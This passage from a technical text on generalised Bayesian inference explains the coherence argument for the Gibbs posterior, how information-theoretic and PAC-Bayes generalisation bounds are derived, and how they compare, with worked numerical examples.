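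### The coherence argument

With so many possible rules, one might ask why anyone should prefer the exponential formula. Bissiri and colleagues argue that it is the only rational way to update a distribution with a loss. Their premises are:

1. There is a rule that turns a prior and the losses on the data into a new distribution, and it needs no other information.
2. Updating on one batch of data and then on another gives the same result as updating on both together. This is the coherence condition.
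3. Ruling out some candidates before the update gives the same result as ruling them out afterwards.
4. If the loss of some candidates rises and the rest stay the same, the total weight of those candidates falls.
5. Data that give every candidate the same loss change nothing.
6. Adding the same constant to every candidate's loss changes nothing.

The proof works with the odds of one candidate, A, against another, B. Since constants don't matter, the new odds depend only on the old odds, t, and on l, the loss of A minus the loss of B. The new odds can therefore be written as φ(l, t).

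With a third candidate, C, the odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. By the third premise, we can update each pair on its own, so this must still be true after the update. If B and C have equal losses, the odds between them stay at some value s, so φ(l, ts) = φ(l, t) × s. Setting t = 1 gives φ(l, s) = φ(l, 1) × s, which means that data multiply the odds by a factor m(l) = φ(l, 1), whatever the odds were before.

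Updating on two batches with loss differences l and h multiplies the odds by m(l) × m(h) if done in turn, and by m(l + h) if done together. Coherence requires these to be equal for all l and h. The only decreasing functions that satisfy this are m(l) = exp(−wl) with w > 0. The weights must therefore be proportional to p(θ) exp(−w × total loss), which is the Gibbs posterior with λ = w.

Bissiri and colleagues prove this for three candidates. They say it extends easily to a countable list, but a continuous range of settings, as in a neural network, would need more work. They offer a second derivation, which assumes that the analyst minimises expected loss plus some penalty for moving away from the prior. The penalty must then be the KL divergence for the updates to be coherent.

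The argument shows that w must be the same for every batch, but doesn't determine its value. λ must therefore stay constant, so β must grow in proportion to n. An analyst who keeps β at 10 while the data grow from 5 points to 10 halves λ from 2 to 1, which breaks coherence. Retuning λ after each batch also breaks coherence.

### Giving up coherence

People who use other divergences reject the second premise. To see what this involves, take two models with equal prior weight and two batches of data. Each batch gives the first model a total loss of 0 and the second a total loss of 1, and λ = 1. The table gives the weight of the first model under the usual penalty and under the reversed penalty, KL(p‖q):

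| Penalty | After one batch | After two batches in turn | After both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖p) | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.707 | 0.841 | 0.809 |

With the reversed penalty, the answer depends on how the data were divided. Ordinary variational inference isn't coherent either. It uses the usual penalty but restricts the allowed q, so the first approximation may discard information that the second update needs.

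Knoblauch and colleagues accept this drawback. In their view, coherence is desirable only if the prior is exact and computing power is unlimited, and they aim to avoid both assumptions. Their reasoning is strongest for neural networks. Coherence requires that yesterday's posterior can serve as today's prior, which makes sense if both represent what the analyst knows. If the first prior was only a convenient default, an analyst may reasonably want to limit its influence differently.

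Their own axioms are weaker. In the 2022 version, the solution must minimise some combination of expected loss and divergence from the prior, and this must give the Gibbs posterior when the divergence is KL and every q is allowed. These axioms imply that the combination is a sum. But they allow any divergence, so the choice of divergence has to rest on how well the results perform.

Incoherence matters more when the data arrive in a stream, because the analyst gets different answers from the same evidence and has no obvious way to choose between them. Nobody has to choose between 0.841 and 0.809 when a network trains once on a fixed dataset.

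### What the distribution means as a belief

If one of the models produced the data and the prior is sound, the Bayesian posterior gives the probability that each model is the true one. With a general loss, q(θ) can't mean this, because a waiting time of 4 minutes did not produce the clinic's data, and a classifier with a 3% error rate is neither true nor false. Bissiri and colleagues interpret q(θ) as a degree of belief that θ has the lowest population loss. For the clinic, this is a belief about the median. They stress that this belief is valid in its own right, not an approximation to some other posterior.

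There is a good case for calling the method Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior belief about a definite quantity, updates it coherently and gets Bayes' rule whenever the loss is log-loss and λ = 1. This interpretation also gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior a meaning under misspecification. If every model is wrong, a posterior weight can't be the probability that a model is true, but it can still express a belief about which model is closest to the source in KL divergence.

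The case against is that Bayes' rule is a theorem about conditional probability. It starts from a joint distribution over models and data, which a loss function doesn't supply. *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses* therefore argues that a posterior from a deliberately wrong model "cannot claim to be Bayesian". The paper adds that people who think of the method as Bayesian may make practical mistakes, such as ignoring λ, or giving it a prior and expecting to learn the right value from the data, which does not work.

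The dependence on λ is the more serious difficulty. With the waits in minutes, the clinic's belief that the median is 4 minutes is 39% at λ = 0.5, 56% at λ = 1 and 79% at λ = 2, and all three satisfy every premise of the coherence argument. Until someone justifies a value of λ, only the ranking of the candidates is meaningful, not the percentages.

Martin and Syring accept that the update is coherent but do not find this "compelling justification" for using it. They judge a Gibbs posterior by how it performs over repeated samples. For example, a region with 95% of the weight should contain the θ with the lowest population loss in about 95% of datasets. This demand is reasonable because it gives the percentages a testable meaning. They also describe a more modest view, common in machine learning, that q is just a device for drawing models with low loss. PAC-Bayes theory requires only this,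 and Bissiri and colleagues agree that minimising a bound does not by itself make q a belief.

Some recent work tries to express uncertainty without a prior or a likelihood. Simeone and Romano group it with generalised Bayesian learning under the name "post-Bayes", and their main example is the martingale posterior. The analyst specifies how to predict further data from the data so far, simulates many extra data points and finds the θ that minimises the loss on the enlarged dataset. Repeating this many times gives a distribution over θ. For the clinic, this distribution would be the spread of the medians of the enlarged datasets. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change any of these medians, so the choice between minutes and hours no longer matters and there is no λ to set.

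However, the analyst then needs a good model of future waiting times, which is what the clinic used a loss to avoid. Simeone and Romano argue that getting such a model may still be easier than choosing a prior and a likelihood, now that large pretrained models can predict many kinds of data.

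## Why does limiting information limit overfitting?

The coherence argument justifies the Gibbs posterior as a way to update beliefs, but it gives no reason to expect low loss on new data. A different argument gives such a reason, and it works even if q is only a device for drawing models. The source could have produced many datasets, and this argument is based on how strongly the learned model depends on which one the analyst got.

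### Mutual information

A learner is any rule that turns a dataset D into a distribution q_D, from which we draw a model θ. Standard training is the case in which q_D puts all its weight on one model. Averaging over datasets gives

q̄(θ) = E_D[q_D(θ)],

which describes what someone would expect the learner to return if they knew the source but had not seen the data. The mutual information between the model and the data is the average KL divergence of q_D from q̄:

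I(θ;D) = E_D[KL(q_D‖q̄)].

The mutual information between the data and the chosen model is zero if the learner returns the same distribution whatever the data. With k models to choose from, it is at most ln k.

Suppose the data consist of one toss of a fair coin, and one model always predicts heads while the other always predicts tails. The loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so both models have a population loss of 0.5. Standard training picks the model that matches the toss, which gives a training loss of 0, a generalisation gap of 0.5, and mutual information I(θ;D) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats between the model and the data. A learner that ignores the toss has an average training loss of 0.5, an average gap of 0, and zero mutual information.

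Now suppose that the coin has two heads. Standard training still reaches a training loss of 0, but it returns the same model every time, so the mutual information and the gap are both zero. Anything that all datasets from a source have in common affects q̄ but adds nothing to I(θ;D). The mutual information measures only how much the model depends on chance features of the sample, and a learner can fit noise only through that dependence.

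### From mutual information to a limit on the gap

The bound needs a condition on how widely the loss varies. A loss is σ²-sub-Gaussian if, for every model θ and every number t,

ln E[exp(t(ℓ(θ,z) − L(θ)))] ≤ t²σ²/2.

A Gaussian variable with variance σ² meets this condition with equality, so the condition limits large deviations from the mean at least as tightly as a Gaussian does. Any loss between a and b satisfies it with σ = (b − a)/2, which gives σ² = 1/4 for a loss between 0 and 1. Log-loss has no upper limit in general, but if every model gives every outcome a probability of at least 0.01, it lies between 0 and 4.61, and σ² is about 5.3.

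Averaging over n independent data points divides σ² by n. For any model chosen before seeing the data, therefore,

E_D[exp(t(L(θ) − L_D(θ)))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/(2n)).

The proof compares two ways of pairing a model with a dataset. In the real pairing, θ is drawn from q_D. In the scrambled pairing, θ is drawn from q̄ independently of D, as if it had been trained on a separate dataset from the same source. The KL divergence of the real pairing from the scrambled one equals I(θ;D).

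Let G be the expected gap, averaged over datasets and over the models drawn from q_D. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to the two pairings, with f equal to t times the gap, gives

tG ≤ I(θ;D) + t²σ²/(2n).

For positive t, dividing by t gives

G ≤ I(θ;D)/t + tσ²/(2n).

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2n I(θ;D))/σ, where its two terms are equal. Negative values of t give the same limit on −G, so

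|G| ≤ √(2σ² I(θ;D)/n).

This is the main result of Xu and Raginsky's *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017). It extends a bound that Daniel Russo and James Zou had proved for finite sets of models.

For a choice among three models, the mutual information is at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10, whatever the selection rule. With n = 1,000 and a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is then at most √(2 × 0.25 × 1.10/1,000), or about 0.023. With the log-loss described above, the limit is 0.108.

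Using the same data twice raises the limit on overfitting. Suppose an analyst uses the 1,000 points to choose one of three network designs, and then again to choose one of ten settings for that design. Xu and Raginsky show that the information from successive steps adds up, so the total is at most ln 3 + ln 10 = 3.40 nats, and the limit for a loss between 0 and 1 rises to 0.041.

The bound is only an upper limit, so the gap can be practically zero even when the mutual information is large. For example, a learner could always return a coin model with θ ≈ 0.5 and record the whole dataset in digits too far after the decimal point to affect its predictions.

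Neural networks come close to this case. When the weights θ are continuous, their exact values may identify the dataset, and I(θ;D) is then often infinite. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) calls controlling the mutual information the main challenge for information-theoretic bounds. This is hardest for ordinary network training, where the only randomness may come from the starting weights and the order or selection of the data.

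One way to tighten the bound, which *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) describes, is to use the information that θ carries about each data point separately. Another is to start with n pairs of data points, toss a coin for each pair to decide which member to train on, and measure how much θ reveals about the tosses to someone who knows the pairs. This conditional mutual information can't exceed n ln 2, so it is always finite. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) derives both the ordinary and the conditional bounds from a single construction.

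### From the bound to the objective

The bound suggests choosing a learner that minimises the average training loss plus I(θ;D)/β. Nobody can do this directly, because I(θ;D) depends on q̄, which depends on the unknown source. For example, an analyst who has seen one head can't tell whether the mutual information of standard training is 0.693 nats, as with a fair coin, or zero, as with a two-headed coin.

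The way round this is to replace q̄ with a prior p that the analyst fixes in advance. Writing ln(q_D/p) as ln(q_D/q̄) + ln(q̄/p), and averaging over models and datasets, gives

E_D[KL(q_D‖p)] = I(θ;D) + KL(q̄‖p).

The last term is never negative, so the average KL divergence from any prior is an upper bound on the mutual information. The two are equal when p = q̄, so q̄ is the best prior on average. Khribch and Alquier (2025), in *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds*, credit this result to Catoni's 2007 monograph and say that Russo and Zou later rediscovered it independently. Because q̄ is unknown, proofs often use an approximation.

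A poor prior can make the limit much worse. Suppose the analyst spreads the prior evenly over 1,000 models, but standard training picks only three of them, equally often. The average KL divergence is ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats. Only 1.10 of these are mutual information, and the other 5.81 arise because the prior also covers 997 models the learner never picks. With n = 1,000 and a loss between 0 and 1, the extra 5.81 nats raise the limit on the expected gap from 0.023 to 0.059.

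The second step removes the square root. Let K stand for the average KL divergence. For any β > 0,

√(2σ²K/n) ≤ K/β + βσ²/(2n),

because the right-hand side minus the left is the square of √(K/β) − √(βσ²/(2n)). Adding the average training loss to both sides gives

E_D E_q[L] ≤ E_D[E_q[L_D] + KL(q_D‖p)/β] + βσ²/(2n).

The expression in square brackets is the objective of information risk minimisation, and this is how *Learning with Limited Samples* derives the method. The last term does not depend on q. The first is an average over datasets, so the analyst can minimise it by minimising the bracket separately for whichever dataset is observed. The analyst can do this with the Gibbs posterior, without knowing the source or σ.

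Splitting the square root into two terms does not loosen the bound if β makes the terms equal. For the choice among three models with an equal prior, and with K at its maximum of ln 3, they are equal at β = 94 and add up to 0.023, as before. At β = 10 the sum is 0.111, and at β = 1,000 it is 0.126.

This gives a reason to penalise movement away from the prior, but it doesn't make the Gibbs posterior the only sensible learner. The Gibbs posterior is special only because it minimises this particular upper limit. Xu and Raginsky list other ways to limit the mutual information, such as adding noise to the data before training, erasing some data points, or rounding the trained weights. They also analyse a learner that adds noise to each model's training loss and picks the model with the lowest total.

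### The exact gap of the Gibbs posterior

For the Gibbs posterior, an exact formula can replace the upper limit. It uses the KL divergence between the real and scrambled pairings in both directions. One direction gives the mutual information. The other gives what information theorists call the lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards), and the sum of the two is the symmetrised KL information, I_SKL(θ;D). Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *An Exact Characterization of the Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, proved that

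G = I_SKL(θ;D)/β.

The derivation takes three lines, with E_real and E_scr for averages under the two pairings:

1. I_SKL(θ;D) = E_real[ln(q_D/q̄)] + E_scr[ln(q̄/q_D)] = E_real[ln q_D] − E_scr[ln q_D], because θ has the same distribution in both pairings and so ln q̄ cancels.
2. For the Gibbs posterior, ln q_D(θ) = ln p(θ) − βL_D(θ) − ln Z. The first term depends only on θ and the last only on D, so both cancel too.
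3. What remains is β(E_scr[L_D] − E_real[L_D]). In the scrambled pairing the data are new to the model, so this is β times the average population loss minus the average training loss, or βG.

The proof doesn't require a sub-Gaussian loss or even independent data points. It also shows that the expected gap of a Gibbs posterior is never negative.

The one-toss example illustrates the formula. With equal prior weights, the Gibbs posterior gives the model that matches the toss a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−β)):

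| β | Weight on the matching model | Mutual information | Lautum information | Expected gap | Limit from mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.231 | 0.236 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.434 | 0.381 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.603 | 1.325 | 0.482 | 0.549 |
| → ∞ | 1 | 0.693 | → ∞ | 0.500 | 0.589 |

In each row with a finite β, the expected gap equals the sum of the two kinds of information divided by β. The bound from the mutual information is close to this gap when β is small and looser when β is large.

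A second exact formula relates the gap to stability. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) measures how far the Gibbs posterior moves when one training point is replaced with a fresh one, using the KL divergence summed over both directions. The expected gap is the sum of the average movements for all n points, divided by 2β. In the one-toss example at β = 1, a fresh toss changes the result half the time, and each change moves the posterior by 0.924 nats. The average movement is therefore 0.462 nats, and the expected gap is half of that, 0.231.

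The exact formula also leads to a simpler limit. Since the lautum information is never negative, I(θ;D) ≤ βG. Putting this into the bound of Xu and Raginsky gives G ≤ √(2σ²βG/n), and therefore

G ≤ 2σ²β/n.

For a loss between 0 and 1 this is β/(2n), which Xu and Raginsky also quote from earlier work. They use it to limit the population loss itself. The Gibbs posterior's objective can't exceed that of putting all the weight on the model θ* with the lowest population loss. Averaged over datasets, the Gibbs posterior's population loss is therefore at most

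L(θ*) + (1/β) ln(1/p(θ*)) + β/(2n).

With three equally weighted models, n = 1,000 and β = 47, the last two terms add up to 0.047. The learner's expected population loss is therefore at most 0.047 above that of the best model, whichever model that is.

Simpler bounds can fail to show how quickly the gap shrinks. If β grows in proportion to n, as it does under ordinary Bayes, the bound 2σ²β/n stays the same however much data arrives. But Aminian and colleagues calculate the exact gap for estimating the mean of data with squared error as the loss. If the data and a Gaussian prior both have a variance of 1, and β = n/2, the gap is 2/(n + 1), which falls from 0.02 with 99 data points to 0.0002 with 9,999. The bound based on information about single data points falls only as 1/√n, so it shrinks about tenfold over the same range, compared with a hundredfold for the true gap.

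Exact formulas for other learners needed correction. An earlier paper had assumed that if the data points are independent and come from the same source, they also have the same distribution given the learned model. Perlaza (2026), in *Corrections to "The Method of Gaps"*, gives a counterexample with two data points, each either 0 or 1. The learner returns one model if only the first point is 1 and a different model if only the second is, so its output can show which point was 1. Perlaza corrects the formulas by averaging over the data points. The Gibbs posterior does not have this problem, because it uses the average loss, which is the same whatever the order of the data.

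### Averages over datasets

All these results concern an average over datasets, most of which the analyst will never see. Suppose a learner has a gap of 1 on one dataset in a hundred and no gap on the rest. Its expected gap is only 0.01, but an analyst who holds the bad dataset still has a gap of 1 and cannot tell from the average that the dataset is bad.

Xu and Raginsky do limit the probability of a large gap, but their theorem requires many data points. With a loss between 0 and 1 and I(θ;D) = ln 3, it requires about 5,130 to keep the gap below 0.1 with 95% probability. If the learner is choosing among three fixed models, applying a standard inequality for averages of bounded losses to each model in turn requires only 240.

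The average also covers all inputs, so bounds of this kind give no usable measure of uncertainty for an individual input, as Simeone and Romano point out. A small gap means that the training loss is close to the population loss, but the predicted probabilities can still be badly calibrated.

*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) finds that earlier bounds on the average generalisation gap do not track the true gap in ordinary neural network training when the flatness of the solution varies. A solution is flatter when the loss changes less as the weights move.

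The analyst can't compute I(θ;D) from one dataset, but can often compute or estimate KL(q_D‖p), because it depends only on the prior and the learned distribution. PAC-Bayes bounds use this divergence to put an upper limit on the population loss for that dataset.

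## How do PAC-Bayes bounds turn it into a guarantee?

The basic PAC-Bayes bound requires independent data points and a σ²-sub-Gaussian loss. The analyst fixes a prior p, an inverse temperature β and a failure probability δ before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data,

E_q[L] ≤ E_q[L_D] + (KL(q‖p) + ln(1/δ))/β + βσ²/(2n)

for all distributions q at once.

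Only E_q[L_D] and KL(q‖p)/β depend on q, and their sum is the objective of information risk minimisation. The Gibbs posterior therefore minimises the bound. *Learning with Limited Samples* describes this as a more principled derivation of the method than the one from mutual information, because the bound holds for all q and depends on the unknown source only through σ. For a loss between 0 and 1, we can always take σ² = 1/4.

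PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and "Bayes" refers to the prior and the learned distribution. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2025) credits John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson with starting this line of research in 1997, followed by David McAllester with papers in 1998 and 1999. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) traces the basic version above to a preprint by Catoni.

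As an example, take a classifier with ten weights. The prior gives each weight an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After training, q consists of narrower bell curves, with standard deviation 0.1, and their centre m lies at a distance of 1.96 from zero. For d weights and standard deviations s_q and s_p,

KL(q‖p) = ‖m‖²/(2s_p²) + (d/2)[s_q²/s_p² + ln(s_p²/s_q²) − 1].

Moving the centre contributes 1.92 nats and narrowing the curves contributes 18.08, for a total of 20. Suppose that n = 1,000, that models drawn from q misclassify 8% of the training points on average, and that δ = 0.05. At β = 429, the bound is

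0.08 + (20 + 3.00)/429 + 429/8,000 = 0.08 + 0.054 + 0.054 = 0.187.

The analyst can therefore report that models drawn from q will misclassify at most 18.7% of new points on average. The 95% means that if many analysts each collected a dataset and applied the bound this way, at most 5% of them would report a limit below the true error rate.

### The proof

The proof has three steps.

1. **Bound an exponential moment.** For any fixed model, the sub-Gaussian condition gives E_D[exp(β(L(θ) − L_D(θ)))] ≤ exp(β²σ²/(2n)). Let U(D) = E_p[exp(β(L − L_D))] be the average of this exponential under the prior. Since p does not depend on the data, we can swap the order of the two averages, and so E_D[U(D)] is also at most exp(β²σ²/(2n)).
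2. **Apply Markov's inequality.** A quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. For example, no more than 5% of people can earn over 20 times the average income, because otherwise they alone would earn more than everyone together. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, ln U(D) ≤ β²σ²/(2n) + ln(1/δ).
3. **Change the measure from p to q.** The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, with f = β(L − L_D), gives β E_q[L − L_D] ≤ KL(q‖p) + ln U(D) for every q. Inserting the limit on ln U(D) and dividing by β gives the bound.

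The first two steps replace the term (1/β) ln U(D), which was 0.080 in the earlier example with three models and β = 10. With 100 data points, a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, its computable replacement is 0.312. The limit is looser because it must hold for every possible source.

### Why q can depend on the data

The bound can fail only in the second step, on datasets where U(D) is unusually large. The set of these datasets depends on p and β but not on q. On every other dataset the third step works for all q, so the analyst can look at the data, try many distributions and report the one with the lowest limit.

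The prior, however, cannot be chosen after seeing the data. Suppose the labels of 1,000 training images are fair coin flips, and a lookup table has memorised them all. Its training error is 0 and its error on new images is 0.5. If the analyst put the whole prior on this table after seeing the data, the KL divergence would be 0 and the bound would wrongly put the error on new images at no more than 0.039. The first step fails because it applies only to a model fixed before seeing the data, and this table depends on the data.

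Each model has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of matching all the labels, so if the prior is fixed beforehand, the models that match them hold a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ share of it on average. The KL divergence is therefore at least 693 nats on average. At 693 nats, the bound can't go below 0.590, which is consistent with the true error of 0.5.

There are legitimate ways to get a better prior. One is to build it from part of the data and evaluate the bound on the rest, an idea that Alquier credits to Matthias Seeger. Another is to let the prior depend on all the data, but only weakly. A method for choosing a prior is ε-differentially private if replacing one training point changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, show that such a prior remains valid if ln(1/δ) becomes

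ln(2/δ) + nε²/2 + ε√((n/2) ln(4/δ)).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this adds 1.2 nats at ε = 0.01 and 10.4 nats at ε = 0.1. The better prior tightens the bound only if it reduces the KL divergence by more than that.

### Choosing β

β also has to be fixed in advance, because each value has its own set of bad datasets. An analyst who picks β after seeing the data could land in any of these sets, and together they may be much more likely than 5%.

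This is inconvenient because the best value, β = √(2n(KL(q‖p) + ln(1/δ)))/σ, depends on the KL divergence and hence on the data. It is 429 in the example, but it would be 253 if the KL divergence were 5 nats and 908 if it were 100. A poor guess loosens the limit, to 0.220 at β = 200 and 0.209 at β = 800.

This rule is easy to break. Banerjee and Montúfar point out that two published bounds were incorrect because they optimised β "for free". Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, find the same mistake in another paper and note that the first two bounds were later corrected.

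In one simple case the analyst does know the best β in advance. If the prior gives M models equal weight and the analyst will pick one of them, the KL divergence is ln M whichever one it is. With the best β and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

L(θ) ≤ L_D(θ) + √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)).

Bounding each model's gap separately and adding up the failure probabilities gives the same limit. Alquier's example has 100 classifiers and 1,000 data points. If the best classifier has an error of 0.26 on these points, its population error is at most 0.322 with 95% probability. The PAC-Bayes bound also works for a continuous range of models, where adding up failure probabilities model by model does not.

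In the general case, the analyst can instead use a union bound, which adds up failure probabilities over values of β. The analyst fixes a grid of G values and allows each a failure probability of δ/G. The chance that the bound fails for at least one of them is then at most δ, so the analyst can use whichever value gives the lowest limit. This loosens the bound only by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(G/δ).

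Because G appears inside a logarithm, even a large grid raises the limit only slightly. A grid of all the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 gives a limit of 0.202 in the example. Alquier recommends a grid of powers instead, such as 1, e, e², …, e⁶. These seven values give a limit of 0.192, at β = e⁶ ≈ 403, which is only 0.005 above the limit for an analyst who had guessed β = 429.

A bad choice of β loosens the bound for a Gibbs posterior and can also make its predictions worse, because the posterior itself changes with β. As Alquier observes, the model that standard training returns does not depend on β, so a bad choice only loosens its bound.

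### McAllester's bound and the kl bound

Some bounds avoid β altogether. McAllester's 1999 bound, for the share of points that a classifier gets wrong, is

E_q[L] ≤ E_q[L_D] + √((KL(q‖p) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8)/(2n − 1)).

In the example it gives 0.235. In 2004, Andreas Maurer's work reduced the constants, and the bound became

E_q[L] ≤ E_q[L_D] + √((KL(q‖p) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

which gives 0.196. This is still above the 0.192 from the grid of seven values, because here the extra term ln(2√n) adds 4.1 nats while the grid adds only ln 7 = 1.9. Alquier notes that the grid always wins with enough data, but that the square-root form can be better for small samples.

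A tighter bound comes from measuring the gap differently. For two numbers between 0 and 1, let

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

which is the KL divergence of a coin that lands heads with probability a from one that does so with probability b. John Langford and Seeger proved a first version of the kl bound in the early 2000s, and Maurer sharpened it. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all q at once,

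kl(E_q[L_D]‖E_q[L]) ≤ (KL(q‖p) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The proof follows the same three steps, with n kl(L_D(θ)‖L(θ)) in place of β(L(θ) − L_D(θ)). Maurer showed that the average of the exponential of this new term is at most 2√n when n is at least 8. A final step uses the convexity of kl to move the average over q inside kl.

In the example the right-hand side is 0.0271, so the analyst looks for the largest r with kl(0.08‖r) ≤ 0.0271. Since kl(0.08‖0.15) is 0.0225 and kl(0.08‖0.16) is 0.0282, the answer lies between 0.15 and 0.16, and a finer search gives 0.158. The same inequality gives a lower limit of 0.032.

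The square-root form follows from the kl bound through Pinsker's inequality, kl(a‖b) ≥ 2(a − b)². This step loosens the bound considerably when errors are rare. For a = 0.08 and b = 0.158, kl is 0.027 but 2(a − b)² is only 0.012. The gap arises because the square-root form allows for the variance of a fair coin, 0.25, whereas a classifier that is wrong 8% of the time has a variance of only 0.074.

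The kl bound and the square-root form differ most when the models make no training errors. In that case, with a KL divergence of 20 nats and 1,000 data points, the kl bound is 0.027 and the square-root form is 0.116. With 10,000 points, they are 0.0028 and 0.038. Ten times as much data reduces the kl bound almost tenfold and the square-root form about threefold.

The kl bound is harder to minimise over q, because it has no explicit formula and is not convex in q. One remedy, which Alquier credits to Thiemann, Igel, Wintenberger and Seldin, is a slightly looser bound that holds for every λ between 0 and 2 at once:

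E_q[L] ≤ [E_q[L_D] + (KL(q‖p) + ln(2√n/δ))/(λn)]/(1 − λ/2).

With β = λn, the part in square brackets is the objective of information risk minimisation plus a term that does not depend on q. The analyst can therefore alternate between finding the best q for a fixed λ and the best λ for that q. For the q in the example, the lowest limit is 0.178, at λ = 0.55.

### Zhang's exponential inequality

Hellström and colleagues write that the PAC-Bayes and information-theoretic approaches developed almost separately, and that researchers in each rediscovered results from the other. Banerjee and Montúfar derive both kinds of bound from one inequality, Zhang's information exponential inequality.

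The inequality replaces the population loss with a similar quantity that needs no assumption about the loss:

M(θ) = −(n/β) ln E[exp(−(β/n) ℓ(θ, z))].

Banerjee and Montúfar call this the annealed expectation. It gives low losses more influence than high ones, so it is never larger than L(θ). Because the data points are independent, the average of exp(−βL_D(θ)) over datasets is exactly exp(−βM(θ)). Therefore

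E_D[exp(β(M(θ) − L_D(θ)))] = 1

for every model. Averaging over the prior and changing the measure, as in the proof of the basic bound, gives Zhang's inequality:

E_D[exp(β E_q[M − L_D] − KL(q‖p))] ≤ 1.

As Zhang emphasises, the right-hand side is a constant that does not depend on how the learner chooses q. Two bounds follow directly:

- By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, E_q[M] ≤ E_q[L_D] + (KL(q‖p) + ln(1/δ))/β for all q at once.
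- By Jensen's inequality, which here means that the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponential, E_D E_q[M] ≤ E_D[E_q[L_D] + KL(q‖p)/β].

*Exponential Stochastic Inequality* (2023) introduces a notation for inequalities of this type that expresses both bounds in a single line.

To bound the population loss L, we still have to relate it to M. If the loss is σ²-sub-Gaussian, L(θ) is at most M(θ) + βσ²/(2n). The first bound then becomes the basic PAC-Bayes bound, and the second becomes the average bound from which the previous section derived information risk minimisation. With q̄ as the prior and the best β, this average bound also gives the mutual-information bound of Xu and Raginsky. Optimising β adds no extra term to the bound, because every term is an average over datasets and so does not depend on the observed dataset.

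### Catoni's bound

If each prediction is simply right or wrong, we can calculate M exactly from the error rate:

M(θ) = −(n/β) ln[1 − L(θ)(1 − exp(−β/n))].

Solving for L gives the bound in Catoni's 2007 monograph:

E_q[L] ≤ [1 − exp(−(β E_q[L_D] + KL(q‖p) + ln(1/δ))/n)]/(1 − exp(−β/n)).

The right-hand side rises with β E_q[L_D] + KL(q‖p), so the Gibbs posterior minimises this bound too. In the example, the best β is 715, and the limit on the average of M is then 0.112. The exact formula converts this into a limit of 0.151 on the error rate, while the sub-Gaussian conversion would give 0.202 at the same β.

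The table compares the bounds for the example:

| Bound | How the analyst sets β | Upper limit on the average error |
|---|---|---|
| McAllester, 1999 | Not needed | 0.235 |
| Square-root form with Maurer's constants | Not needed | 0.196 |
| Basic bound | From a grid of seven values | 0.192 |
| Basic bound | 429, fixed in advance | 0.187 |
| Thiemann and colleagues | From the data | 0.178 |
| Catoni | 429, fixed in advance | 0.160 |
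| kl bound | Not needed | 0.158 |
| Catoni | 715, fixed in advance | 0.151 |

Catoni's bound is the lowest only if the analyst happened to fix β near 715. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a version that holds for all β at once, with ln(1/δ) replaced by ln(2√n/δ). Its lowest value in the example is 0.158, the same as the kl bound, because the kl bound equals the lowest of these Catoni bounds over all β. They point out that the q with the lowest kl bound is therefore also a Gibbs posterior, with a β that depends on the data. Minimising the kl bound is thus also a form of information risk minimisation.

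Changing the formula alone would probably tighten the limit only a little further. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues showed that any convex function of the training and population losses gives a bound of this type, and that two such functions give the kl bound and Catoni's bound. Alquier reports later work suggesting that no function gives a lower limit than the kl bound on average, apart from the term ln(2√n). Tighter limits would then have to come from a better prior or from other information about the losses, such as their variance.

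### What the guarantee covers

All these bounds limit the average loss of models drawn from q, but in practice people often use the mixture prediction instead. With log-loss, the bounds also hold for the mixture prediction, because −ln is convex and so the mixture's loss is never higher than the models' average loss. For the three coin models and posterior weights in the first section, the average loss on a fair coin is 0.929 and the mixture's loss is 0.825. A majority vote between classifiers has a weaker guarantee. It is wrong only where models with at least half of the weight are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice the models' average error rate, or at most 0.316 if that average is at most 0.158.

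An analyst who draws one model θ from q and keeps it needs a modified bound. Alquier shows that the basic bound holds for θ if ln(q(θ)/p(θ)) replaces the KL divergence and L(θ) and L_D(θ) replace the averages over q. The probability is then over the random draws of both the data and θ.

A computed limit also does not reveal whether another learner could have done better. For the Gibbs posterior g, Alquier proves a second kind of bound that compares it with the best possible choice. With probability at least 1 − δ,

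E_g[L] ≤ min_q {E_q[L] + 2(KL(q‖p) + ln(2/δ))/β} + βσ²/n.

The proof applies the basic bound to g, and applies its mirror image, which limits the training loss in terms of the population loss, to every other q. With three equally weighted models, 1,000 data points, a loss between 0 and 1, and β = 196, there is a 95% probability that the Gibbs posterior's average loss is within 0.098 of the best model's. Alquier's corresponding limit on this gap, averaged over datasets, is 0.023, half the 0.047 in the previous section. The limit for the dataset in hand is therefore about four times as large as the limit on the average.

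### Losses without an upper limit

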